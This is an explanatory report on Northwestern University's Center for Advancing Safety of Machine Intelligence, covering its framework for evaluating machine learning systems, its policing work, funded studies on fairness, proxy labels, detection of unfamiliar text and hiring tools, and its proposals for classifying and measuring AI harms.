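# CASMI's research on AI harms and sociotechnical safety under Kristian Hammond

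## What is CASMI, and how does it say a machine learning system should be judged?

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub at Northwestern University in Illinois. It supports research on the harm that machine learning systems do to people, and on where that harm begins in the systems' development and use. Its funding comes from UL Research Institutes, the nonprofit research arm of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an organization that has worked on product safety since 1894.

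The center's director, Kristian Hammond, is a professor of computer science at Northwestern who also co-founded Narrative Science, a startup whose software turned data into prose. In Northwestern Engineering's *Making AI Safety a Priority*, he says he aims to "go beyond platitudes" and work out what safety means for AI once people are using it.

A machine learning system is a product or service whose behavior depends on a model trained on data, together with the way people use it. CASMI's researchers care about the use as much as the model. Two hospitals could get quite different results from the same diagnostic software because doctors at one trust its output too much. Researchers call this outlook sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology along with the people, institutions and assumptions that also shape its effects.

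CASMI grew out of the Machine Learning Impact Initiative, a project that Northwestern's engineering school and UL began in 2020 to map the effects of machine learning on human health and safety. The initiative held workshops in November 2020 and June 2021. UL then committed $7 million over three years to a full research hub, as Campus Technology reported in *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022). The center opened in April 2022, and its first projects started that spring at six universities. A second group followed in November 2022, with work to begin in January 2023. It included eight projects at seven institutions and received $2.2 million, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. Each project could receive up to $275,000, which was also the average.

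It is harder to establish what has happened to CASMI since 2024. The center won a Chicago Innovation Award in November 2024. Its second group of projects had to finish by that December, which is also the date of the latest item on the stored copy of its *News* page, and UL's three years ran out soon afterwards. CASMI still described itself in the present tense in mid-2026, and Northwestern Engineering's partnership page, *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence*, presents the hub as jointly led by Northwestern and UL. None of this confirms a renewal or a closure. Both the present-tense descriptions and the lack of recent news are weak evidence of whether the center is active, since universities leave old pages up for years.

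### Facts first, then judgment

The center's main intellectual contribution is its Evaluation Framework, a method for judging what a machine learning system does to people. Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe it most fully in *Separating facts and evaluation*. They argue that the dozens of AI ethics codes from governments, companies and professional bodies, built on words like fairness and transparency, are too general to act on. Opacity may bother nobody in a model that picks advertisements, for example, but could be reason enough for a bank to reject one. Detailed studies of single products are, in their view, too specific, because a good critique of face recognition in shops doesn't carry over neatly to policing.

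Their answer was to work at a level between the two, which they call the domain. A domain, such as journalism, medicine, law or manufacturing, is a set of people who knowingly share an enterprise and roughly agree on its purpose.

An evaluator who follows the framework first collects facts about the system under three headings, without yet judging whether they are good or bad.

- **Data.** Where did the records come from, and who or what is missing? Did an input form nudge people toward certain answers? What did engineers change when they cleaned the records, filled gaps or merged sources?
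- **Algorithm.** Which features did the developers choose, and how did they train, test and retrain the model? How accurate is the result, and how far can anyone see into its workings?
- **Interaction.** What does the system do for its users: recommend, diagnose, decide? Who are those users, and can they tell when it is wrong?

Jenkins and colleagues give an example of holding off judgment. Some systems hand control to a human when the machine can't decide. The evaluator first records this as a fact about the design, and later judges whether it is appropriate for the system's use. Handing over control may suit a credit assessment but be dangerous in a moving car.

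Evaluators then judge the system by the domain's own goals and values. A goal is an outcome that people in the domain aspire to bring about. In medicine, this means the purpose of the profession, whatever a given doctor's motives. A value is a quality they want to protect while pursuing the goal, and it rules out some ways of reaching it. For example, a teacher may want to spur her students' interest but think it wrong to lie to them to do it. Evaluators identify goals and values by talking to practitioners and reading professional codes. At the November 2020 workshop, 52 researchers and practitioners tried to identify goals and values in small groups. For journalism, they listed informing the public and checking those in power as goals, and fairness and balance as values.

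The method works well on one of the paper's own cases. A recommendation algorithm that shows people what they like seems appropriate for advertising. Facebook used similar algorithms to pick news, where they work against one purpose of journalism, which is to tell people things they need to know but would not have chosen to read.

The other case is less convincing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and Jenkins and colleagues consider its use by parole boards. They think it would be out of place even if its predictions were perfect, because parole exists to rehabilitate prisoners and return them to society, and the score pulls a board's attention toward prediction. But the workshop's list of goals for law also includes deterring crime and maintaining order, and someone who starts from those goals could reasonably want the perfect predictor.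 The verdict depends on which goal the evaluator chooses, and Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled procedure for trading goals or values against one another.

Another question is who defines a domain's goals. One workshop participant objected that goals belong to people, not domains. The reply was that evaluators can settle for an account of the goals that most reasonable practitioners would accept. That seems fair for journalism, but it is more awkward for criminal justice, where the people with most at stake, defendants and prisoners, are not practitioners. Jenkins and colleagues want evaluations to include feedback from affected people and want communities to help settle trade-offs, but their definition of a domain still starts with its insiders.

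### Can the facts really come first?

Jenkins and colleagues give practical reasons for separating the two steps. Describing a system and judging it take different methods and experts, and the results go to different audiences. People who agree on little else can often agree on how to establish what is in a data set, so it helps to get that part done before the argument starts, which also makes clear what the argument is about.

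One objection is that no one records everything about a system, so someone has to choose which facts to collect. An evaluator asks whether a data set covers all skin tones, rather than all shoe sizes, because of a prior belief about which gaps hurt people. Evaluators can't say whether the data is representative until someone has picked the population and the groups that matter.

Others have made the point more generally. *Assembling Accountability*, a report on impact assessments for algorithms, treats "impacts" as evaluative constructs, so assessors partly create what they measure. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) argues that designing an evaluation raises ethical problems of its own. *Atomist or holist* (Greene et al.) describes a lasting split in data science between people who think facts are and should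 be separate from values and people who reject that view.

Jenkins and colleagues concede that design decisions are often value-laden. They claim only that describing a system is a different job from evaluating it, and that claim holds. Once the list of questions exists, a police chief and a civil rights lawyer can both check whether a model used arrest records, and they should get the same answer. But writing the list already requires some idea of harm, because the framework directs evaluators to design decisions that could matter to the later judgment.

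The framework's users seem to have noticed this problem. When Jenkins and the philosopher Duncan Purves applied it to policing in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (2023), they reversed the order, setting out the goals and values of policing before gathering any facts, because an evaluator needs to know which standards apply. This is a better procedure, though it gives up the idea that the first step is neutral. The evaluator uses values to choose the questions, answers them with facts, and then uses the values again to judge the answers.

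### From unanswered questions to a research program

Using the framework soon raises questions that nobody knows how to answer, such as whether a data set is representative of the population, whether retraining reinforces a system's own errors, and whether the way software frames a solution skews the user's decision. CASMI turned such questions into a research agenda, the *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022). It contains about 200 research questions under 19 themes: five on data, five on algorithms, four on interaction and five on evaluation. CASMI based the roadmap on workshops and conversations with researchers and practitioners.

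The theme on proxies, for example, has eleven questions. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as when developers predict health care costs because they can't easily measure health. The two may correlate well over the whole population, but costs are a worse measure of health for people with poor insurance, who spend less because they get less treatment. A model trained on costs will then underestimate how sick they are. The questions include how a developer can test a proxy against the quantity it stands in for, how anyone can find the groups for whom it fails when the overall correlation looks fine, and how much the predictions change if the developer picks a different proxy.

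Other themes cover records of how a data set has changed over time, ways to test proprietary systems from outside, the handover of control in self-driving cars, and competing definitions of fairness. The questions vary widely in difficulty. One is what it would take to develop courses on proxies for data engineers, which a university could do in a year, while the question of how to model goals that are hard to quantify may never have a general answer.

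CASMI's *Call for Proposals* for its second round of funding, which closed in September 2022, offered $250,000 to $275,000 for up to two years of work. The center favored research on problems in the data pipeline, choices developers make in training, interfaces that steer or mislead users, and ways to measure effects on individuals and communities. It also preferred proposals that involved affected communities and promised a usable product, such as a tool, a benchmark or a set of guidelines.

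The call also listed the kinds of proposals that would probably fail: theoretical research in ethics or on the formal properties of machine learning, building particular machine learning systems, and building or cleaning data sets for one use. A philosopher with a new theory of fairness and an engineer with a better cancer classifier would both have been unlikely to get funding. CASMI wanted methods that connect such theories to such systems, which fits its founding complaint that principles did not reach practice. But some hard problems in its own framework, such as how to weigh one value against another, are partly theoretical, so proposals to solve them were also unlikely to be funded under this call.

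### The framework applied to policing

The framework got its most thorough public trial in policing. Some police departments use software to forecast where crime is likely, and send patrols there. This is usually called predictive policing, but Purves and Jenkins prefer "place-based algorithmic patrol management" because the software rates places, not people. In June 2022, CASMI hosted a two-day workshop on it with developers, police, lawyers, social scientists and community advocates. The report by Purves and Jenkins came out in August 2023. It makes 63 recommendations, all voluntary, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing*.

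Purves and Jenkins treat preventing crime and disorder as the core goal of policing, and they devote a separate section to legitimacy. Data is a concern because arrest records partly reflect where police went. A model trained on them sends officers back to the same neighborhoods, where they make more arrests, and those arrests confirm the forecast. Purves warns that this loop can harm minority communities even when no one collected the data in a biased way. Interaction matters too. Research on patrols suggests that officers should spend no more than about 15 minutes in one spot, and developers can build in that limit by giving no credit for staying longer.

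Purves and Jenkins say the natural first question about any such technology is whether it will benefit society. They ask instead how to improve these systems, because police had already been using them for more than a decade. They do not recommend a moratorium, but they allow that using the software may not be ethically acceptable at all if developers and departments can't meet the standards.

If the goal is to prevent crime, then by the framework's own logic the question they set aside, whether the software prevents crime, should matter most. The evidence is mixed at best. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* finds that the effects shrink as the tests get more rigorous: a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, and the most favorable study had several authors with a financial stake in the product. At a workshop recorded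 in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker saw value in an independent body that would weigh costs and benefits before departments adopt such tools widely.

Purves and Jenkins also helped run an experiment on ResourceRouter, a live patrol system sold by the company SoundThinking, using models from four unnamed police agencies. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Two of the paper's five authors work for SoundThinking. ResourceRouter divides a city into 250-meter squares and estimates the risk of crime in each one for every police shift. It learns from about 150 features, such as past crime, weather, nearby roads and census figures. Many of these features correlate with race, and the team wanted to know whether they could remove the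 worst ones without making the forecasts less accurate.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the model on all the features and record each one's gain, which is how much it contributes to the predictions.
2. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with a census measure of race or ethnicity.
3. Remove features that fail a fixed cut-off, and retrain.
4. Score the remaining features on gain and correlation together, remove any that score above a set tolerance, and retrain.
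5. Repeat step 4 until no feature is over the line, accuracy has dropped by more than 10%, or five rounds have passed.

With *g* for gain and *c* for correlation, the score in step 4 is

(log(2 + 10*gc* + 20*gc*³) − 0.69) / 2

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so a feature with no influence, or no correlation with race, scores roughly zero. The cubed term makes the score rise faster as the correlation gets stronger. A feature with a gain of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.6 scores about 0.12, which exceeds the strictest tolerance in the study (0.05) but not the looser ones (0.15 and 0.3). The developers made a value judgment in choosing these numbers, and they set different tolerances for different crimes, partly to reflect how costly each crime is.

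The team measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a square and shift where a crime happened as riskier than one where none did. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The team trained 2,804 models in all and tested on the last six months of data, which the models had not seen.

Accuracy barely changed after feature removal. In one city, with the share of Hispanic residents as the measure and the strictest tolerance, five rounds of removal lowered accuracy from 0.842 to 0.836 for burglary and from 0.911 to 0.907 for larceny, and raised it from 0.866 to 0.871 for motor vehicle theft. One sentence in the results says that removal "did significantly degrade" performance, but the tables and abstract show that a "not" is missing. The features that most often correlated strongly with race were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income.

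This result is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The team had added extra census features to the production model to give the procedure more to work on, and census features dominate the list of strong correlations. Some of those correlations may therefore come from the features the team added. The team also defends the limit of five rounds by noting that only about 4% of training runs reached the fifth, but that percentage counts every model they trained, including the starting ones. Of the 322 runs that entered the repeated removal in step 4, 114, or more than a third, were still going in round five.

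The choice of race measure is also a judgment. The team used four measures, the shares of Black, Hispanic, white and nonwhite residents. Different measures led to the removal of different features, and Einarsson and colleagues say that the right choice depends on a city's history and population. Anyone filling in that part of the fact sheet must first decide whose treatment to worry about.

Einarsson and colleagues raise the largest difficulty themselves. The forecasts stayed accurate because the features overlap, so when household income is removed, something else in the data carries much of the same information. The model may therefore be sending patrols to the same streets as before. They add that this would not obviously be discrimination if independent evidence showed that crime really was concentrated there. But they measure crime by calls to the police, and how often people call depends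 on how far they trust the police. The experiment shows that developers can remove features that track race with little loss of accuracy. To find out whether residents would notice any difference, someone would have to compare where the patrols go before and after the features are removed.

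## What did the funded projects find about where harms begin?

CASMI's *Projects* page lists 18 awards, but two appear twice, so there are 16 distinct projects. The page groups them by the framework's categories of data, algorithm, interaction and evaluation. Interaction has the most, with eight projects on subjects including manipulative design in consumer products, assistive robots, and recommendations for people with mental illnesses.

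Five studies from the center's list of results together cover AI development from raw records to a finished product. In three of them, a step that developers take to improve a system sometimes made it worse.

### Cleaning the data

Real records have gaps, odd values and wrong labels. Companies that retrain their models every night use software to repair the records, because nobody has time to check them by hand. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues asked whether these repairs help some groups more than others.

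The team took five public data sets from the census, finance and health care, each with 1,000 to about 379,000 records. Standard software flagged missing values, outliers (numbers far from the rest) and labels that looked wrong. It then filled the gaps, replaced the outliers with a typical value such as the column's average, and flipped the suspect labels. They trained 26,400 models, with and without the repairs, and compared them.

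The researchers measured fairness in two ways, as the gap in precision and the gap in recall between a privileged and a disadvantaged group, such as men and women. Precision is the share of people approved by the model who deserved approval, and recall is the share of deserving people the model approved. A bank cares about precision because it loses money on bad borrowers, while a good borrower cares about recall because they want to be approved.

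The table counts configurations, which are combinations of data set, group, error, repair method, model and fairness measure. "No clear change" means any difference was not statistically significant.

| Type of error | Fairness worse | No clear change | Fairness better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 51 | 128 | 37 | 216 |
| Outliers | 74 | 273 | 31 | 378 |
| Wrong labels | 14 | 18 | 10 | 42 |
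| All | 139 | 419 | 78 | 636 |

Cleaning usually made no detectable difference to fairness, but when it did, it was nearly twice as likely to worsen it as to improve it. Checking accuracy would not have caught this, because in 60 of the 250 configurations where cleaning improved accuracy, it made fairness worse. By Guha and colleagues' own counts, outlier repairs that raised accuracy worsened fairness in 23 configurations and improved it in 15, though they write that such repairs are more likely to improve it.

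Whether cleaning appeared to help or hurt fairness depended heavily on the measure used. Cleaning widened the gap in recall in 32.7% of configurations and narrowed it in 7.5%. It widened the gap in precision in 11% and narrowed it in 16.9%. A bank that cares about precision and checked only that measure would conclude that cleaning helped somewhat.

Records about disadvantaged groups had more missing values in four of six comparisons, but outliers and suspect labels showed no such pattern, so some of the harm probably begins when the data is repaired rather than in the original records. In one census data set, for example, people under 18 have no occupation on record because the question doesn't apply to them. Software that fills the gap with the most common occupation assigns that occupation to children. If it enters a constant marker for "missing" instead, the model can learn from the fact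 that the value is missing. For gaps in categorical data like this, the marker improved fairness in 22 configurations, compared with 15 for the other methods.

Developers can usually avoid the damage if they check for it. Guha and colleagues sorted the results into 40 cases by data set, group, type of error and fairness measure. In 38 of them, at least one repair method did not make fairness worse.

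However, these data sets have no verified clean version, so nobody knows how many of the flagged records were wrong. The definition of a group can also reverse a result. In an extended version with the same title, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) compared people with two advantages, such as white men, to people with two disadvantages, such as Black women. Repairing missing values tended to improve fairness between these groups, but tended to worsen it between groups defined by sex, race or age alone.

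Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They argue that fairness and accuracy scores computed from biased data are biased too. If past discrimination shaped the labels in a lending data set, then the labels for who "deserved the loan" are doubtful. This objection doesn't show that automated cleaning works, because it casts doubt on the good results as much as the bad ones.

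### When the label is a stand-in

Labels can also be wrong because developers chose a bad proxy. CASMI's roadmap gives the example of health care costs, which understate the needs of patients with poor insurance. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct for a bad proxy and how the correction can go wrong.

Suppose that a hospital treats high costs as the sign that a patient needs extra care. Two kinds of error are possible. Some patients without the need run up high costs anyway, and their share is the false positive rate, α. Some patients with the need have low costs, and their share is the false negative rate, β. The rate at which the proxy appears is then

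proxy rate = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

Take a group of patients with a true risk of 0.30, a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.40. (These numbers are invented.) The proxy rate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.215, so a model that learned the proxy perfectly would understate the group's risk by more than a quarter. With known error rates, the hospital can solve the equation for the true risk:

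true risk = (proxy rate − α) / (1 − α − β) = (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.30

A second hypothetical group is just as sick but better insured, with a false negative rate of only 0.10 and a proxy rate of 0.305. If the hospital offers extra care to the patients with the highest scores, the better-insured group gets it first.

In practice the correction is harder, because the hospital's own decisions affect both the costs and the patients' health. Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed data from a well-known audit of a program for high-risk patients. Across the whole population, the cost proxy had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 38%. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%, so the correction can't use the same pair of error rates for everyone. The rates probably differ because doctors watch enrolled patients more closely, which produces bills whether or not the patients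 are sicker.

Enrollment may also prevent the outcome the model should predict, such as a heart attack. The hospital needs to know a patient's risk with and without the program, but its records show only what happened under the choice it made.

Past enrollment decisions can also skew the training data. If doctors enrolled the sickest patients, the remaining patients are unusually healthy, and their records include few patients like those for whom the model's predictions matter most. The team's method gives extra weight to unenrolled patients who resemble enrolled ones and corrects for the proxy's errors at the same time.

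This still requires α and β, which nobody can observe directly when true need is hidden, so the team gets them from outside knowledge. If some patients certainly have no need, their true risk is zero, and by the equation their proxy rate equals α. If others certainly have the need, their proxy rate equals 1 − β. A reliable estimate of how common the need is overall can replace either fact.

In simulations with 60,000 cases, a model that ignored all these problems was right 47% to 56% of the time. The full correction reached 73% to 75% accuracy when it used the true error rates, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. Its accuracy was only 65% to 69% when it estimated the error rates from the data.

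The team also used data from two real trials, one on public health insurance in Oregon and one on job retraining, and flipped some of the recorded outcomes at known rates. The correction did poorly whenever it assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, the highest estimated risk was only about 0.85. The team could see this because they had the unflipped outcomes, which a hospital using a proxy would not have.

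The method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same treatment. That is false in the insurance example, where the problem is that the proxy fails some patients more than others. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ by group. The correction also magnifies mistakes when error rates are high. With error rates of 37% and 38%, it divides by 0.25, so a mistake of 0.02 in the proxy rate becomes a mistake of 0.08 in the risk. A hospital would probably do better to measure need directly in a sample of patients than to rely on assumptions about error rates.

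A companion paper, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023), identifies five sources of bias in proxy labels. It also reviews earlier experiments on how people make decisions with algorithms. Only a small fraction of those experiments had examined anything related to these biases, according to the summary on CASMI's *Outcomes* page.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on good labels can still fail on text unlike its training data, and it may do so with its usual confidence. A safer system would detect the unfamiliar input and pass it to a person. The standard way to build such a detector was to first fine-tune a language model, that is, train it further on the kind of text it would handle in use. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested whether that step helps.

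Their detector uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. Similar texts have points near each other. The detector stores the points for a collection of familiar texts, then measures how far a new text is from them, for instance by the distance to one of its nearest neighbors. If the distance is over a threshold, the detector flags the text. Uppaal and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts would pass, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed.

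The team used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as the unfamiliar ones, the best fine-tuned model mistook 24.8% of the unfamiliar texts for familiar ones. The model without fine-tuning mistook none. It also identified every unfamiliar text in five of the six other collections that the team compared with the newsgroup posts, and missed less than 2% of the sixth, a set of movie reviews.

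This happens because fine-tuning changes where the model places texts. The original model puts all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, far from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning teaches the model to tell topics apart, which splits the cluster into several, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between them.

The detector fails when the unfamiliar texts come from the same domain as the familiar ones. The team divided one collection of news items by topic and treated some topics as familiar and the rest as new. Before fine-tuning, the model missed 84.5% or 93.9% of the texts on new topics, depending on how it measured distance. A detector that flagged texts at random would have missed 95%. The best fine-tuned models still missed about 47%.

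This is a serious limit because the second kind of failure is often more dangerous. A hospital's model for reading X-ray reports is unlikely to receive a movie review, but it may well receive a report, in the usual style, on a disease that was missing from its training data. The original model also can't do the sorting. It picked the right topic for about 5% of the newsgroup posts, no better than chance. A developer would therefore need two models, or could compromise by stopping fine-tuning early. In one test, a standard detection score (100% is perfect) fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten.

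### Telling people what the model can't see

A person who works with a model often has information that the model lacks. A hotline worker who screens reports of child abuse hears the caller's voice, while the software uses only administrative records. Workers in earlier studies were unsure which information the software had. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether telling people what information a model lacks leads to better decisions.

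They asked 664 people in the United States to estimate the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's estimate. The model lacked three of these facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the true price after each guess for the first 12 houses, and the last 12 were the test.

One group got no notice about the missing facts. Another got a single notice at the start. The last group got the notice at the start and again with every house, with the three facts highlighted.

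Participants with a lot of experience browsing for homes had tended to disregard the model, but constant reminders led them to rely more on a combination of its estimate and the facts it lacked. The reminders also led less experienced participants to give more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

But their guesses did not become reliably more accurate. People in all three groups beat the model, by about $17,500 on average without prompts, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with constant reminders. Neither prompted group differed significantly from the group without prompts. Among the less experienced, the single notice increased errors slightly. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have made people distrust the model without showing them how to use it better. That is plausible, but the effect was barely significant and came from one of several comparisons, so it could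 be due to chance.

The experiment's design made it hard for prompts to show a benefit. Participants saw only eight facts and got immediate feedback in training, so they could work out for themselves what the model was missing. About 80% mentioned at least one of the three facts when they explained their guesses. Hotline workers may have hundreds of facts to consider and rarely learn quickly whether they were right. Prompts might help more there, though later results aren't very encouraging. In a July 2024 paper, De-Arteaga and Holstein reported two online experiments in which, according to CASMI's summary, prompts again changed judgments without always improving them.

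People also risk counting the same information twice. Heating type predicts price well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other inputs already contained most of the same information. A person who hears that the model doesn't use heating type might adjust its prediction anyway. Participants mostly learned to ignore heating type, perhaps because nearly all the training houses had the same kind.

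### Hiring scores that change with the file format

People outside a company can rarely inspect its data or its model, but they can test what the finished product does. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate job applicants' personalities from résumés and online profiles. CASMI lists the paper among its outcomes, though the team ran the audit from November 2020 to September 2021, before the center opened.

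The team wanted to know whether the scores were valid, meaning that they measured what the seller said they measured. They could not test this directly without knowing the applicants' true personalities, so they tested whether the scores were stable. If a product gives the same person two very different scores for extraversion, at least one must be wrong, whatever the person is like. Stability doesn't prove validity, though, since a program that rated extraversion by the number of letters in a surname would also give the same person the same score every time.

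Ninety-four graduate students in technical fields at New York University took part, and most supplied both a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. The team ran different versions of this material through both products and measured how well the scores agreed using correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rank people identically and 0 means they are unrelated. A standard psychometrics text sets 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests that affect individuals.

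Both products fell far short when the source changed. The correlation between Crystal's résumé scores and its LinkedIn scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, depending on the trait. Humantic AI's lowest correlation was 0.09. Some disagreement is reasonable because a résumé and a LinkedIn profile contain different information. But both companies let employers rank applicants in a single list that mixes scores from both sources, which makes sense only if the sources are interchangeable.

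Score changes caused by file format are harder to excuse. When the team gave Crystal the same résumés as PDF files and as plain text, the correlations between the two sets of scores were about 0.82 for two of its four traits. The "steadiness" score roughly doubled with the PDF for two people and roughly halved for another two. Humantic AI was much more consistent, with correlations of at least 0.98 between PDF and Word files.

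When a résumé contained both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, Humantic AI's product permanently connected the two. The team then submitted a page that was blank except for the email address and got back the same personality scores. In one case, the product connected a participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

The audit had few participants, and they had similar backgrounds, which can lower correlations. Some of Humantic AI's résumé and LinkedIn scores came four months apart, so changes to the product may explain part of the difference. Humantic AI also noticed the audit after a week, and the team could not rule out that the company changed something in response. Still, these problems are not enough to explain correlations near zero, and Rhea and colleagues were justified in concluding that neither product was then a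 valid basis for hiring decisions. Both products may be quite different today.

Crystal did pass one test perfectly, giving identical scores when the team resubmitted the same résumés a month later. That shows only that the software was consistent. To show that the scores meant anything, someone would have to compare them with established personality tests and with people's later job performance.

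## How does CASMI propose to define, measure and prevent harm?

A gap in recall between men and women, or a personality score that changes with the file format, is a fault in a system. It becomes a harm when it causes someone to lose a loan or a job. The funded projects mostly did not study such harms, but CASMI addressed harm directly in a series of workshops that began in January 2023.

### Four meanings of "safe"

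The January workshop brought together AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields to ask why nobody could say what a safe AI system is. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from May 2023, wrote up the group's answer. Aviation has it easier, they point out, because everyone can see whether an aircraft reached its destination with its passengers unharmed. An AI system might count as safe in any of these senses:

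- It does no harm to people.
- It does more good than harm.
- It does less harm than the system it replaces.
- It has the potential to do less harm than the system it replaces.

Driverless taxis show how much these senses differ. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On those figures, the cars are safer than what they replace. They are not free of harm, since about 18 injury crashes remain for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how one weighs convenient rides against injuries. The cars had the "potential" to do less harm even before they were on the road, so that sense of the word excludes almost nothing.

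That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. None of the four senses quite fits this decision, because the regulators were acting on danger, which injury counts don't reflect until later.

### Three classes of harm and five steps

Einarsson and colleagues recommend working on specific types of harm instead of trying to judge whole systems. They sort harms by who suffers them.

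Individual harms affect particular people without singling out a group. Their examples include car crashes, an automated system that fired a man by mistake, navigation apps that sent drivers toward wildfires, and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and hospitalized a group of workers. They trace these harms to bugs and poor planning, which can be easy to fix but hard to find before someone gets hurt.

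Group harms come from systematic bias, as when a hiring system learns to rate women lower. The white paper attributes most of these harms to biased data. They are easier to catch in advance because people who know the field can inspect the data, but harder to repair because someone has to collect better data or correct the existing data.

Societal harms affect a large part of the population, and they often come from systems that work as intended. A feed that keeps one teenager scrolling for an hour does little damage, but it may do a great deal when millions of teenagers use it every day. By the time anyone notices the harm, the system is already widely used.

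Sorting harms by victim is clear enough, but its link to causes is weaker. Guha and colleagues found that standard data-cleaning software can widen the gap between groups, so an expert who inspected and approved the original records could still miss the source of a group harm.

The white paper then proposes five steps.

1. **Identify** the types of harm, by learning from safety workers in older fields and by studying recorded incidents.
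2. **Map** types of system to the harms they tend to cause, so that a developer of, say, a recommendation system knows what has gone wrong before.
3. **Quantify** the harms, since wrongly firing people is not as bad as killing them.
4. **Remediate** harms from existing systems.
5. **Prevent** harms from new ones.

For the third step, Einarsson and colleagues suggest combining the severity of a harm with the scale of the system. They give no formula, only an example chart with severity on one axis and usage on the other. On it, a mild harm from a very widely used system can be as bad as a grave harm from a little-used one. Car accidents sit at high severity and low scale, and they warn that more driverless cars with the same accident rate would move these accidents toward the corner where both are high.

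For cars, that conclusion leaves out human drivers. If each Waymo trip replaces one driven by a person and crash rates stay the same, a fleet ten times larger will have ten times as many crashes but still make the roads safer overall. The chart suits social media better because a feed doesn't obviously replace something more harmful.

The last two steps are the least developed, and the white paper calls them largely speculative. Its main proposal is an audit that would work like the UL mark on electrical goods. UL can't ban a product, but buyers look for its mark, so manufacturers submit to its tests. An AI audit could show that a system is free of known harms. It would probably do less about societal harms, since a test before release would find little wrong with a system that works properly and causes harm only at scale. Workshop participants also discussed legislation and liability, but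 Einarsson and colleagues doubted that lawmakers could write good rules before the field had agreed on which harms to target.

### A scorecard for human impact

Ranking harms by severity requires a unit of severity. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) tried to supply several such units with their Human Impact Scorecard. CASMI funded the 15-month project.

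The scorecard is based on the capabilities approach, a theory of well-being from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. In this theory, how well people's lives go depends on what they are actually able to do and be. For example, someone who never criticizes the government still has the capability of free speech if she could criticize it safely. Jenkins and Nericcio list 12 capabilities, including a life of normal length, bodily health, practical reason, play, relationships with others, and control over one's material conditions. They added one themselves, a healthy natural environment.

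They prefer a list to a single measure because single measures distort assessments of harm. If evaluators ask how much people would pay to avoid a harm, for example, the wishes of the rich count for more. They also hope people who disagree about moral theory can accept the list.

An evaluator builds a scorecard by identifying the goals and values of the domain, as in CASMI's Evaluation Framework, and choosing the capabilities that match them most closely. She then picks an established metric for each capability, such as life expectancy for a full life or the share of income spent on rent for material conditions. If a capability has no good metric, she rates it in words. She lists the results in a table without combining them into a total score.

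In one of the three case studies, which Jenkins and Nericcio describe as lightly fictionalized, a Department of Homeland Security official must buy a face recognition system to control entry to a secure building. Product A is more accurate than Product B, but it needs detailed images and extra biometric data, while Product B works with poorer images. The scorecard measures length of life in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply years by their quality, so ten years at 80% of full health count as eight.

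| Capability | Metric | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | Life expectancy, in QALYs gained | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Change in how safe people say they feel | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort over loss of privacy, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that Product A involves a far greater loss of privacy for a marginal gain in QALYs. But calling the gain marginal already requires weighing life against privacy, and the table gives the official no way to do that. The table also doesn't specify whose QALYs these are. If the difference of 0.4 applies to each person in the building, everyone gains almost five months of healthy life. If it is spread over a thousand people, each gains about three and a half hours.

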